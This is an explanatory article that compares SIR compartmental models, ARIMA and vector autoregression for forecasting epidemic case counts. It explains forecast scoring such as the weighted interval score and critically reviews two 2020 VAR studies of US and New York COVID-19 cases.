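# Comparing vector autoregression, SIR compartmental models and ARIMA for forecasting epidemic case counts

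## The three kinds of model and how their forecasts are scored

Epidemic forecasting uses past data on a disease to estimate how many cases, hospital admissions or deaths it will cause in a coming period. Health departments mostly need to know how many cases to expect in the next one to four weeks. In the United States, research teams have worked together on such forecasts since 2013, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up FluSight, a forecasting challenge for influenza. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2022) describes the similar challenges that followed for Ebola, dengue and COVID-19.

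Three kinds of model are commonly used to forecast epidemic case counts. Compartmental models, of which the susceptible-infectious-removed (SIR) model is the simplest, simulate transmission from person to person. ARIMA models extrapolate case counts from their own past values. Vector autoregression (VAR) also uses past values of other series, called covariates, such as temperature, mobility or deaths. In *A Vector Autoregression Prediction Model for COVID-19 Outbreak*, Wang, Zhou and Chen (2021) fitted a VAR to US data from 2020 and called it "different from and better than SIR and ARIMA", arguing that the other two do badly when an outside force acts on the epidemic.

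Epidemiologists usually take nearly the opposite view. Lauer, Brown and Reich (2020), in *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health*, separate mechanistic models, which represent how infection spreads, from statistical models, which project patterns in past data. They write that mechanistic models can flexibly incorporate factors such as interventions and changes in behaviour, while statistical models assume that incidence will keep following past patterns. SIR is mechanistic, while ARIMA and VAR are statistical, so on this view a VAR should share much of ARIMA's difficulty in accounting for a new lockdown or vaccine. Which view is more accurate depends on how outside influences enter each model's equations.

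### SIR-type models

Kermack and McKendrick published the SIR model in 1927. It divides a population of N people into those still susceptible to infection (S), those now infectious (I) and those who have recovered or died (R, for removed). Three equations describe the flows between the groups:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

The transmission rate, β, is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. Only a fraction S/N of the population is still susceptible, so I infectious people cause βSI/N new infections per day. The recovery rate, γ, is the rate at which infectious people stop being infectious. In this basic version, the infectious period follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/γ, as *Daily Profile of COVID-19 Infections in Germany, throughout the Pandemic* (2025) points out, so a γ of 0.2 per day means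 an average of five days. The model also assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Modellers loosen that assumption by adding compartments, such as age groups with their own contact rates, or mosquitoes for a disease like dengue. A common variant, SEIR, adds a compartment for people who are infected but not yet infectious.

Taking I out of the second equation leaves dI/dt = (βS/N − γ)I. The expression in brackets is the growth rate of the epidemic:

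r = βS/N − γ

The effective reproduction number, R_t, is the average number of people one infected person infects at time t. That person infects βS/N people a day for 1/γ days, so R_t = βS/(γN), and r = γ(R_t − 1). Infections grow when R_t is above 1. At the start of an outbreak of a new disease, almost everyone is susceptible, so r is close to β − γ. The starting value of R_t is R₀, so R₀ = 1 + r/γ, the form in *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase of infectious disease* (2015).

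With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, R₀ is 1.5 and the initial growth rate r is 0.1 per day, so infections double about every seven days. Once a third of the population is immune, S/N equals γ/β, so R_t is 1 and growth stops. When 40% are immune, r is −0.02 per day and the epidemic shrinks, even though nobody has changed their behaviour.

To forecast with an SIR model, an analyst finds the values of β, γ and the starting numbers that best reproduce the reported cases to date, then runs the equations forward. The simplest version holds β at its latest value. *Assaying Large-scale Testing Models to Interpret COVID-19 Case Numbers* (2020) instead writes the transmission rate as β(t), which may change with distancing measures and alter the growth rate. This helps to describe past cases, but the forecaster still has to supply a β for next month. Vaccination takes people out of S before they catch the disease.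 The equations can therefore represent both distancing and vaccination, but they do not determine how large the effects will be or when they will begin.

### Early growth as a random walk

While β and S/N barely change, r is constant and the number of infectious people grows in proportion to e^(rt). New infections per day are then a fixed multiple of I and grow at the same rate. If testing picks up a steady share of them, so do daily reported cases, y:

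ln y(t+1) = ln y(t) + r

Adding a random disturbance each day makes this a random walk with drift, in which each value equals the previous one plus a constant step and noise. The forecast for h days ahead is the last value plus h times the constant step (R Documentation, *Random walk models*). *On the Emergence of a Power Law in the Distribution of COVID-19* (2020) reaches the same model from the SIR equations. If the transmission rate β fluctuates, the daily growth factor is random and does not depend on the existing number of cases. COVID-19 growth rates were independent of case numbers in this way up to the end of March 2020.

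An early SIR forecast and a very simple statistical forecast on logarithms can be identical. With 1,000 cases today and r = 0.1, both give 2,014 cases a day in a week and about 16,400 in four weeks. They diverge only when susceptible people start to run out. In a country of 100 million, four weeks of such growth would infect about 154,000 people (assuming tests find every infection), and r would fall from 0.100 to 0.0995. In a city of one million, the same growth would infect 15% of the population and lower r to about 0.054, so an SIR forecast would fall well below the straight line on the logarithmic scale within the month.

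Both models also fail when transmission changes unexpectedly. If restrictions halve β tomorrow, new infections halve at once, r becomes −0.05, and a week later there are about 350 new infections a day. A forecast made today with either model gives 2,014, unless someone lowers β in the SIR model to account for the restrictions.

Constant r is an approximation that holds only briefly. The generalized-growth model of 2015 replaces exponential growth of the cumulative count C with dC/dt = rC^p, where p lies between 0 and 1. When p = 1, growth is exponential. When p = 0, the disease adds the same number of cases every day. For values in between, the doubling time lengthens as the outbreak proceeds. Such slowing was common enough in the first months of COVID-19 to prompt the paper *Why are most COVID-19 infection curves linear?* (2020). A forecaster who assumes constant r in a case like that will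 forecast too many cases, whether r came from a compartmental model or from a straight line drawn through the counts on a log scale.

### ARIMA

ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. The statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins developed systematic methods for applying these models to business and economic data in the 1970s, according to Nau (2014), in *Introduction to ARIMA models*. Three numbers, p, d and q, specify a model. The d says how many times the analyst differences the series, that is, replaces each value by its change from the value before. Writing w for the differenced series, the full equation, as in *Non-seasonal ARIMA models*, is

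w(t) = c + φ₁w(t−1) + … + φ_p w(t−p) + θ₁e(t−1) + … + θ_q e(t−q) + e(t)

The φ terms are the autoregressive part, made up of p earlier values of the series, each with its own coefficient. The θ terms are the moving-average part, made up of the model's last q forecast errors. The constant c sets an average level for w, and e(t) is the new, unpredictable error.

The simplest useful case is ARIMA(0,1,0) without a constant. It uses only one round of differencing, so the expected change is zero and the forecast for every day ahead is the latest value, which forecasters call persistence. Adding a constant gives the random walk with drift, which, when applied to logged case counts, produces the same forecast as the SIR model early in an epidemic.

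ARIMA(1,1,0) adds one autoregressive term. If cases rose from 900 yesterday to 1,000 today and φ₁ is 0.5 with no constant, the model forecasts that each day's rise will be half the previous day's, giving 1,050 tomorrow, 1,075 the day after, and so on towards a ceiling of 1,100. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) includes this specification alongside mechanistic models. The paper's stated reasons are that differencing handles a shifting level and that one extra coefficient is about as much as a short run of data can support.

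A moving-average term adjusts the forecast using a past forecast error. If an ARIMA(0,1,1) model with θ₁ = −0.4 forecast 950 cases for today and 1,000 arrived, the error is 50 and tomorrow's forecast is 1,000 − 0.4 × 50 = 980. The model in effect treats 40% of the error as noise. *ARIMA Models* notes that ARIMA(0,1,1) is the same as simple exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives older ones less weight.

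ARIMA forecasts depend heavily on the model's orders and on whether it is fitted to raw or log counts. The ARIMA(1,1,0) forecast above levels off within days, whereas a random walk with positive drift on log counts grows without limit. A report that "ARIMA" did well or badly in an epidemic is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the orders and says whether the counts were logged.

Many case series also follow a regular cycle, weekly where laboratories report less at weekends and yearly for influenza or dengue. Seasonal ARIMA (SARIMA) models this cycle by adding terms at intervals of one full season, such as the values seven and fourteen days ago for a weekly cycle. The simplest SARIMA model repeats the value from the same point in the previous season. Toutiaee, Sivaraja and colleagues (2021), in *Improving COVID-19 Forecasting using eXogenous Variables*, found a clear weekly cycle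 in daily US COVID-19 deaths and fitted a SARIMA model with a seven-day season.

They also added outside variables, the numbers of people in hospital and in intensive care. Adding such variables turns SARIMA into SARIMAX and plain ARIMA into ARIMAX, where the X stands for exogenous. The right-hand side of the equation gains the terms b₁x₁(t) + b₂x₂(t) + …, with one coefficient for each variable. The objection that ARIMA cannot include outside forces therefore applies only to versions without the X. Plain ARIMA responds to a lockdown only after the lockdown has changed the case count, and then only as fast as its coefficients allow.

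### Vector autoregression

In an ARIMAX model influence runs one way, from the regressors to the cases. A VAR has one equation for every variable, and each equation contains past values of all the variables. OTexts' *Vector autoregressions*, part of an online forecasting textbook, writes out the smallest version, with two variables and one lag, or VAR(1). For weekly cases C and mean weekly temperature T it is

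C(t) = c₁ + φ₁₁C(t−1) + φ₁₂T(t−1) + e₁(t)

T(t) = c₂ + φ₂₁C(t−1) + φ₂₂T(t−1) + e₂(t)

The coefficient φ₁₂ carries the effect of last week's temperature on this week's cases. Least squares, applied to each equation separately, supplies the estimates.

Suppose they come out as c₁ = 200, φ₁₁ = 0.9 and φ₁₂ = −10 for cases, and c₂ = 2, φ₂₁ = 0 and φ₂₂ = 0.8 for temperature. This week there are 1,000 cases and it is 5°C. Next week's forecasts are

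cases: 200 + 0.9 × 1,000 − 10 × 5 = 1,050

temperature: 2 + 0 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 5 = 6°C

To forecast the second week, the equations use the first week's forecasts in place of data: 200 + 0.9 × 1,050 − 10 × 6 = 1,085 cases. Repeating the step gives about 1,109 cases for week three and 1,123 for week four. An error in the temperature forecast therefore affects the case forecast from the second week on.

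In this example, a fall of one degree adds ten cases the following week whether the city has 100 cases or 100,000, because the VAR's equations are additive. In an SIR model, a change in transmission multiplies new infections, so its effect grows with the number of infectious people. Fitting the VAR to the logarithm of cases partly fixes this. An ordinary VAR also estimates φ₂₁, the effect of cases on the weather, even though it should be zero. The equation for the second variable is more useful when that variable is deaths or mobility, because two-way influence is then plausible.

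If the forecasts above run for long enough, temperature settles at 10°C and cases return to 1,000, whatever the starting point. This return to a fixed average is a mark of a stationary system, one whose mean, variance and correlations stay the same over time. In a VAR(1), stationarity requires every eigenvalue of the coefficient matrix, here 0.9 and 0.8, to be smaller than 1 in absolute value. A growing epidemic has no normal level to return to, so the standard remedy is to difference the series first and fit the VAR to the changes. If the individual series are non-stationary but some combination of them is stationary, statisticians call them cointegrated and use a related model with a correction term. None of these methods protects against a structural break, a lasting change in the process behind the data that makes the old coefficients out of date.

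The analyst must choose the number of variables (K) and the number of lags (p). More lags always improve the fit to past data, so analysts usually choose p with an information criterion that rewards fit but penalizes extra coefficients. The Akaike criterion is AIC = 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of coefficients and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. The Bayesian criterion, BIC, replaces 2k with k ln n, where n is the number of observations. Under either criterion, the model with the lowest value is chosen. For 240 daily observations, the penalty per coefficient is 2 under AIC and about 5.5 under BIC, so the two can lead to very different numbers of lags. In the OTexts example of US consumption and income, a small-sample version of AIC selects five lags and BIC selects one. The textbook warns that the small-sample AIC tends to select too many lags, although the one-lag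 model here left some usable pattern in its errors.

Each equation has 1 + pK coefficients, so the total, K + pK², grows with the square of K. The toy model above has six. Wang and colleagues used five variables and eight lags, which makes 41 coefficients per equation and 205 in all. Eight months of daily data provide roughly 240 observations for each equation, or about six per coefficient, and neighbouring days in an epidemic repeat much of the same information. Errors in estimating the coefficients carry over into the forecast, so OTexts recommends keeping K small or using methods that shrink weak coefficients towards zero.

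Least squares can estimate a covariate's effect only if the covariate varied during the training period. If vaccinations were zero throughout that period, their coefficient cannot be estimated, and adding them to a VAR does not help until the campaign is well under way. An SIR modeller without past vaccination data can at least take the vaccine's efficacy from a clinical trial.

### Covariates beyond the forecast date

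A forecaster using a model with covariates may not have the future values it needs. For example, a SARIMAX equation for deaths on a given day contains hospital numbers for that same day, which are unknown when forecasting two weeks ahead. The forecaster can forecast the covariate too, as a VAR does automatically, or assume a path for it, for example that mobility stays where it is. Assuming a path makes the result a scenario, which describes what will happen if the assumption holds. Testing such a model on old data with the covariate's true later values would give it information that no forecaster had at the time.

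Toutiaee and colleagues found that plain SARIMA's error rose from 16.0% at one day ahead to 25.8% at ten days, while SARIMAX's rose only from 13.3% to 14.2%. Such a small increase would be expected if the SARIMAX forecasts had used actual hospital counts from after the forecast date. The authors report that the inputs ended on the day of the forecast, which is evidence against this, but they don't specify which hospital values they used for the days between that date and the day being predicted. Without that information, the gain from the covariates is hard to interpret.

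The third solution uses only lags long enough for their values to be known already, so nobody has to forecast the covariate. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, fitted a separate equation for each horizon from 7 to 21 days. The 14-day equation, for example, uses the case rate and one covariate, each measured today, a week ago and two weeks ago. Statisticians call this direct forecasting, in contrast to the step-by-step recursion of a VAR. However, a covariate helps only if it moves ahead of cases by at least the horizon, or contains information about the current state of the epidemic that the case count has missed.

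The data "already known" on the day of a forecast can also differ from the final figures. In the same study, signals from medical insurance claims arrived three to five days late and changed for weeks afterwards as more claims came in. Case counts arrived after one day but were corrected erratically. Around Charlotte, North Carolina, a spike in reported cases remained in the data until 19 October 2020, when a correction reduced it and changed earlier values too. McDonald and colleagues therefore trained every model on vintage data, the figures available on the day of the forecast. Comparisons that use the final, corrected series are easier to run but tend to overstate the usefulness of heavily revised covariates.

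### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts have to be scored on data that were not used to build the model, because a close fit to past data is poor evidence of forecasting skill. Lauer and colleagues compared 202 models in their own work on dengue haemorrhagic fever in 76 Thai provinces. The model that fitted the training years best had 14 covariates. When they left out one year at a time and predicted it from the others, a model with five covariates did best. On five later years not used in the selection, a model with a single covariate beat the five-covariate one.

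The simplest score for a single-number forecast is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the gap between forecast and outcome. Because an error of 50 cases may be good in one place and poor in another, forecasters compare a model's MAE with that of a simple baseline, such as persistence, which forecasts that each week will match the week before. If weekly cases are 90, 100, 140 and 200, and a model forecasts 110, 130 and 170 for the last three weeks, its errors are 10, 10 and 30, and its MAE is 16.7. Persistence would have forecast 90, 100 and 140, with errors of 10, 40 and 60 and an MAE of 36.7. Dividing the model's MAE by the baseline's gives the relative MAE, here 0.45, and any value below 1 means the model beat the baseline.

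A weak baseline makes any model look better. Toutiaee and colleagues compared SARIMAX with a random walk. Four days ahead, the percentage error was 54.2 for the random walk and 15.2 for SARIMAX; seven days ahead, it was 18.2 and 14.0. The random walk did better at seven days because daily death reports follow a weekly cycle, and its seven-day forecast repeats the figure from the same weekday. Against a baseline that always repeated the same weekday's figure, most of SARIMAX's advantage at four days might well have disappeared.

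Researchers differ on percentage errors in general. Lauer and colleagues favour scores that do not depend on the scale of the counts, because errors are bigger at the peak. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, think bigger errors should count for more. In their view, forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is worse than forecasting two when four occur, but a percentage score treats them as equal. The second argument seems stronger for a department planning beds, and a relative MAE gives larger errors more weight while still allowing comparison with a baseline.

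A single number doesn't show how certain a forecast is, so most public health forecasts now include ranges, or intervals. A 95% interval should contain the outcome about 95 times in 100. A model's coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside its intervals. *EpiFlow* (2026), which describes a system for forecasting disease from wastewater signals, follows common usage in calling a model overconfident if its coverage is below the stated level and underconfident if it is above. Coverage alone cannot rank models, because any model can reach 100% with absurdly wide intervals. Ranking them requires a score that falls as intervals narrow and rises when they miss the outcome.

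The interval score rates forecasts given as a range. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, the score is the width, u − l, plus a penalty of 2/α for every unit by which y falls outside the interval. Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so the penalty is 40 per unit. If that interval is 80 to 120 cases and the outcome is 150, the width is 40 and the miss is 30, so the score is 40 + 40 × 30 = 1,240. An outcome of 110 would have scored 40, because it falls inside the interval and adds no penalty.

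The weighted interval score (WIS) combines several such intervals with the forecast's median, m. Each interval score gets a weight of α/2, and the absolute error of the median gets a weight of one half:

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (α/2) × interval score] / (K + ½)

Here K is the number of intervals. In the example the weight is 0.025, which reduces 1,240 to 31. If the median was 100 and there were no other intervals, the WIS would be (25 + 31)/1.5 = 37.3. A forecast of 100 with no range would score 50, its absolute error. The score is in units of cases, so it can be read as an absolute error that allows for stated uncertainty.

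Widening the interval to 50–170 would cut the score for the same outcome to 18.7, but raise it from 0.7 to 2.0 in an ordinary week, when the outcome is 100. If these were the only two possible outcomes, the wider range would have the lower average score when the bad week came more often than about one time in fifteen. A forecaster does best by stating the range they actually believe, and statisticians call a score with this property proper.

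The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams, asked for a median and 11 intervals, with levels from 10% to 98%. *EpiFlow* describes the WIS as the de facto standard in the field, but its scale differs between papers. McDonald and colleagues double the weights and omit the final division, so the interval above contributes 62, compared with 31 before division in the version of Bracher and colleagues. Ratios to a baseline are the same under both formulas when the intervals are the same, but raw scores from different studies are not directly comparable.

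Bracher and colleagues show that WIS and coverage can rank models differently. In one-week-ahead influenza forecasts for the 2016/17 US season, 80% intervals from a SARIMA model covered 88% of outcomes, and those from KCDE, a more flexible statistical method, covered all of them. SARIMA's coverage was closer to the stated 80%, but KCDE had the better average WIS, 0.25 percentage points against 0.35. The two models' intervals were similar in width, and SARIMA scored worse because it incurred large penalties when outcomes fell outside its intervals.

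The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two forecasts. Suppose one forecast is centred on 60 cases, a narrower one is centred on 80, and 190 cases occur. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome, ranks the first forecast higher because its wider spread made 190 slightly less improbable. The weighted interval score (WIS), for which lower is better, ranks the second higher (87.8 against 103.9) because most of its range was closer to 190. The second forecast would have been more useful to a hospital that had to prepare for 190 patients, though it was still far too low.

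Even a proper score from a fair test can mislead if it is based on too little data. Errors in neighbouring weeks are correlated. A model that misses a turning point is usually wrong for several weeks running, so thirty daily forecasts from one wave may amount to only a few independent trials. A difference of a few per cent between two models over a single wave could therefore easily be luck. The Diebold-Mariano test is the best-known formal test for such a difference, but Lauer and colleagues found that authors in infectious disease forecasting rarely ran formal tests and mostly compared average errors directly.

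## Two vector autoregressions of COVID-19 cases from 2020

Two teams fitted VARs to US COVID-19 cases from 2020 and concluded that the method improves on SIR-type models. Wang and colleagues forecast the national count using weather, deaths and recoveries. Shang, Galow and Galow (2021), in *Regional forecasting of COVID-19 caseload by non-parametric regression*, used case counts from seven counties in and around New York City to forecast cases in each, without weather data.

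### Weather, deaths and recoveries in a national model

Wang and colleagues took their US figures from the COVID Tracking Project, a volunteer effort that compiled state data. Their model has five series from 25 March to 24 November 2020: new cases per day, cumulative deaths, cumulative recoveries, temperature and humidity. They justified including weather mostly by citing studies of pneumonia, such as one from Shanghai in which hospital admissions increased when the temperature was below 13°C.

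For temperature and humidity, the team used data from Washington, D.C., which they thought "could be representative" of the country. But the hardest-hit regions changed over the year. The COVID Tracking Project described a summer surge in the Sunbelt, and in November it reported that hospitalization rates in the Midwest had passed the South's rates from that surge. Washington's weather reflects the season, but it is a poor measure of the temperature where most people were catching the disease. The data also cover only eight months, in which the temperature rose and fell only once, so the model cannot distinguish an effect of cold from an effect of anything else that changed in the autumn.

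Humidity had a correlation of 0.016 with daily cases, so a linear fit would explain less than 0.03% of the variation. Cumulative deaths had a correlation of 0.071, which is surprisingly low for two series that both ended the period far higher than they began. The team kept both variables because other studies had linked them to the disease. A variable with almost no same-day correlation can still be useful, since a VAR uses past values and weather might act with a delay. The paper doesn't compare forecasts with and without humidity, which would test this directly. The recovery series was incomplete and inconsistent because California, Florida and Washington state reported no recoveries and the other states defined them differently.

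The choice of eight lags is also debatable. The team compared one to ten lags under several criteria. AIC was tied for lowest at eight, nine and ten. The Hannan-Quinn criterion, whose penalty lies between those of AIC and BIC, was lowest at eight. BIC, which the paper calls the Schwarz criterion, was lowest at two, which would have meant 11 coefficients per equation instead of 41. An advantage of eight lags is that they include the same weekday a week earlier. But *Var Forecasting Models of the Australian Economy*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, notes that VARs with too many coefficients tend to fit past data very well and forecast poorly.

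The printed coefficients cannot be right. The coefficient for cases four days earlier is −40.62, which would mean that 100 extra cases on one day reduce the count four days later by 4,062. The other lag coefficients are all between 1 and 10 in absolute value, so the table has probably lost the powers of ten from scientific notation. Readers therefore can't tell how much a degree of temperature changes the forecast.

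### Cointegration and series that only rise

An ordinary VAR needs stationary series, and daily cases in 2020 were not stationary. Instead of differencing them, Wang and colleagues tested whether daily cases were cointegrated with each of the other four variables. They used the Engle-Granger test, which MacKinnon (2010), in *Critical Values for Cointegration Tests*, sets out step by step. Each series must be integrated of order one, meaning that it wanders with no fixed level but becomes stationary after one round of differencing. The analyst regresses one series on the other and keeps the residuals, z, which are the gaps between the first series and the fitted line. A second regression then shows whether the gaps tend to close:

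z(t) − z(t−1) = γz(t−1) + e(t)

If the two series move together in the long run, the gap tends to return towards zero, so γ is negative. The test statistic is the estimate of γ divided by its standard error. For two series and about 245 days of data, MacKinnon's formula gives a 5% critical value of about −3.36, and a statistic below this rejects "no cointegration".

The statistics in the appendix of Wang and colleagues range from 0.037 for humidity to 0.086 for recoveries, each with a p-value below 0.0001. Test statistics this small and positive would be far from large enough in magnitude to reject the null hypothesis, so either the column holds something else or the p-values are wrong. In both cases, the table doesn't support the stable relationships that Wang and colleagues infer from it.

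The series make such relationships unlikely. In CDC's *Trends in Number of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths in the US*, the seven-day average of new cases fell from 67,187 on 24 July to 34,637 on 12 September, then climbed to 172,886 by 24 November. Cumulative deaths rose throughout, so no fixed multiple of them could follow cases both down in August and up again in October. It is also doubtful that the series meet the test's condition. Differencing cumulative deaths once gives daily deaths, which rise and fall in waves and may not be stationary either. Temperature has a seasonal cycle and returns to the same range every year, so it does not wander as the test assumes.

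Fitting a model to cumulative counts can also make its estimates look more precise than they are. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, simulated 500 outbreaks at each of three noise levels and fitted a transmission model to the weekly counts and to the running totals. With the running totals, the 99% intervals for R₀ contained the true value only about 25% of the time. Each total includes all the earlier reporting errors, so the errors are not independent, and the totals are smooth, which hides the noise. King and colleagues advise never fitting a model to accumulated data. Their result doesn't apply directly to Wang and colleagues' equation for cases, which predicts daily counts. But a VAR has to forecast all its series, so theirs also fits equations to running totals of deaths and recoveries and uses those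 forecasts to predict cases. Using daily deaths and recoveries would have avoided the problem.

Wang and colleagues checked the model's residuals and found that they averaged almost exactly zero, which least squares with a constant term guarantees. A Ljung-Box test was more useful and found no clear autocorrelation in the residuals (p = 0.20). This favours the model, though it concerns the fit to past data.

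### Twelve checked dates and a December forecast

To test the model, the team ran 30-day forecasts from several dates and compared the forecast for one day each week with the reported count. They also published forecasts for December before that month's counts were available. The reported counts for December below are from the CDC, and the others are from the paper.

| Date (2020) | Forecast | 95% interval | Reported cases | Inside? |
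|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 64,116 | 58,240–69,993 | 58,961 | Yes |
| 16 July | 66,497 | 57,820–75,173 | 70,446 | Yes |
| 23 July | 66,129 | 56,216–76,043 | 71,225 | Yes |
| 30 July | 71,059 | 60,634–81,484 | 68,806 | Yes |
| 25 August | 35,466 | 28,817–42,115 | 36,588 | Yes |
| 1 September | 30,940 | 21,343–40,536 | 42,426 | No |
| 8 September | 30,037 | 17,357–42,717 | 22,137 | Yes |
| 15 September | 32,092 | 16,668–47,515 | 34,904 | Yes |
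| 3 November | 86,890 | 77,433–96,348 | 86,662 | Yes |
| 10 November | 104,960 | 89,508–120,411 | 131,182 | No |
| 17 November | 121,455 | 100,033–142,878 | 156,722 | No |
| 24 November | 152,604 | 123,769–181,438 | 167,012 | Yes |
| 1 December | 176,995 | 161,998–191,993 | 180,796 | Yes |
| 8 December | 185,548 | 160,309–210,787 | 222,606 | No |
| 15 December | 194,945 | 159,893–229,998 | 204,780 | Yes |
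| 22 December | 208,196 | 164,852–251,539 | 195,860 | Yes |

Nine of the first twelve outcomes (75%) fall inside the interval, and the forecasts were too low in all three misses. Wang and colleagues count 10 and 17 November as successes because the outcomes were not far above the upper bound, but those outcomes exceeded it by about 10,800 and 13,800 cases. If the intervals were accurate and the dates independent, three or more misses in twelve would happen about 2% of the time. But two of the misses belong to the same surge, so the evidence that the intervals are too narrow is weaker than it would be if the dates were independent.

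The paper is unclear about when the third test began. The text gives 6 September, but a 30-day forecast from then would end in early October, and the table lists dates in November. The interval widths also suggest a later start, because a VAR's intervals widen with the horizon. The interval for 15 September, 25 days after the second test began, is about 30,800 cases wide. The interval for 3 November is only 18,900 wide, which would be very odd for a forecast made 58 days earlier. A start in late October fits much better, so the November results probably test forecasts made one to four weeks ahead, not two months ahead.

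The paper doesn't say whether the team re-estimated the coefficients for each test, but the interval widths also help answer this. With one set of coefficients throughout, every seven-day-ahead interval would have about the same width. The interval for 9 July is 11,800 wide and the one for 1 December is 30,000, so the team probably refitted the model and didn't use later data to estimate the coefficients for the July forecasts. The tests were still not blind, because the team picked July and August for the small fluctuations in cases over the following 30 days, which a forecaster could not have known. On 2 July, the team would have had about 92 usable days of data to estimate 41 coefficients per equation.

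The December forecasts are better evidence, because nobody could have adjusted the model to the outcomes. Three of the four outcomes fall inside the interval. The exception, 8 December, seems to be outside it whichever data source is used. Lutton (2020), in *Coronavirus case numbers in the United States*, gave the COVID Tracking Project's running total as 14,717,065 that day, and Medical Economics' update of 9 December gave 14,930,563. The difference, 213,498, is also above the upper bound of 210,787. Daily counts are noisy, though, especially so soon after Thanksgiving, and the seven-day average on 8 December, 204,797, would have been inside the interval.

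The model predicted the shape of the wave less well, projecting continued growth to around 240,000 cases a day at Christmas. In the CDC data, the seven-day average peaked at 220,523 on 17 December and had fallen to 206,066 a week later. Only 132,464 cases were reported on Christmas Day itself, largely because laboratories and offices were closed.

Wang and colleagues did not compare their forecasts with a baseline, but the CDC series allows a rough comparison. In the table below, persistence repeats the seven-day average from the starting date, and constant growth continues that average's percentage change over the previous week. The starting date for the November row, 27 October, is an assumption. Each figure is the mean absolute error, in cases per day, over the four dates in the test.

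| Test | VAR | Persistence | Constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 4,100 | 22,000 | 38,100 |
| August–September | 5,800 | 11,000 | 7,200 |
| November | 19,000 | 63,100 | 15,500 |
| December | 15,800 | 28,100 | 24,100 |

The VAR did better than persistence in all four tests and better than constant growth in three. The November result may depend on the start date, since constant growth would have had an average error of about 23,900 with a start on 2 November. The baselines also use CDC figures as they stood in January 2021, after Texas had added 171,505 older probable cases with dates from 1 November to 18 December. The forecasts still seem to have been useful, despite the problems with how the team built the model. However, they don't show which part of the model made them useful, and a regression on the past eight days of cases alone might have done as well.

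### The claim about outside forces

The claim that SIR and ARIMA do badly when an outside force acts rests on only a few sentences of the paper. Wang and colleagues object that SIR produces typical exponential growth because it omits drugs and preventive measures, and that ARIMA cannot include outside variables. Neither objection applies to an SIR model with a changing β or to ARIMAX.

The paper also does not fit an SIR or ARIMA model to the US data, so it has no errors from those models to compare with the VAR's. The VAR has no variable for lockdowns, distancing or vaccination. The team suggests adding social distancing and the number of vaccinations in future, and expects that the model would then predict the fall in infections as a vaccination campaign begins. Their data could not have tested the vaccination part of this proposal, because the series ends before the US campaign began.

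Wang and colleagues point to an outside force only once, when they suggest that Halloween parties and other gatherings caused the November cases that their VAR failed to predict. They describe these gatherings as factors outside the model but offer no evidence that Halloween was responsible. If they are right, their VAR had the same weakness that they attribute to SIR and ARIMA.

### Seven counties around New York

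Shang and colleagues used only case counts. Their model covers New York County (Manhattan), the Bronx, Kings (Brooklyn), Queens, Nassau, Westchester and Rockland. Each county has its own equation, which predicts the logarithm of its new cases from the logarithms of cases in all seven counties one, two and three days earlier. Each equation started with 21 lagged terms and a constant, and the team dropped terms one at a time for as long as doing so lowered the AIC.

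The equation for Manhattan kept ten terms. The largest coefficient, 0.53, is for Manhattan's own cases on the previous day. Because the model uses logarithms, 10% more cases yesterday raise today's forecast by about 5%. The VAR of Wang and colleagues appears to use raw counts, so its coefficients don't describe percentage changes in this way.

Some of the other coefficients are harder to explain. Brooklyn's cases two days earlier have a coefficient of −0.27, so 10% more cases in Brooklyn lower the forecast for Manhattan by about 2.5%. Infections in Brooklyn are unlikely to prevent infections in Manhattan. When counts in neighbouring counties rise and fall together, as these did, a regression can give one county too much weight and offset it with a negative weight on another. The coefficients can still forecast well as a set, but they do not estimate how the virus moved between counties.

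Shang and colleagues call the method non-parametric, by which they mean that it assumes no particular shape for the epidemic curve. In the usual statistical sense it is parametric, since it consists of linear equations with fixed coefficients. They estimated these from data for March to 23 July 2020 and tested the forecasts up to 9 October. The mean absolute errors, in cases per day, were:

| County | Training period | Test period |
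|---|---|---|
| Bronx | 72.0 | 67.7 |
| Kings | 96.1 | 71.2 |
| Nassau | 65.8 | 21.8 |
| New York | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Queens | 109.3 | 88.8 |
| Rockland | 31.9 | 23.5 |
| Westchester | 62.0 | 34.4 |

The errors were smaller in the test period than in the training period in all seven counties, although models normally do worse on new data. This is probably because the training period included the large spring wave, while the late summer was quiet, and smaller counts produce smaller errors. The training data also contained a spike of 1,737 cases on 14 April, when officials added previously uncounted presumed cases.

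Shang and colleagues regard errors of this size as manageable for a county's health services, which is reasonable. The skill of the forecasts is harder to judge. Nassau had 26 new cases on its lowest day in June, and the model projected about 105 a day by 9 October. An average error of 22 is not obviously small against counts in that range. The paper has no persistence baseline, which would probably have been hard to beat in such a calm period. It also doesn't test forecasts based only on each county's own cases, so the value of the neighbours' data is unknown.

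### One long forecast or many short ones

How to interpret the test-period errors depends on what data the model had when it made each forecast. It may have made a single forecast on 23 July for the next 11 weeks, using its own predictions as inputs, which would be impressive. Or it may have received each day's actual counts and predicted only the next day, and forecasts that short would be of little use to a hospital planning its beds.

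The paper supports both readings. In the results, Shang and colleagues write that the model gave the expected number of cases "at one-step-ahead" throughout the 11 weeks. They also report that the error did not grow as the forecast moved further from July, which is normal for a series of one-day forecasts but unusual for a single long one. But the captions and the table of errors describe the forecasts as multi-step, and the methods section describes a simulation from 23 July to 9 October.

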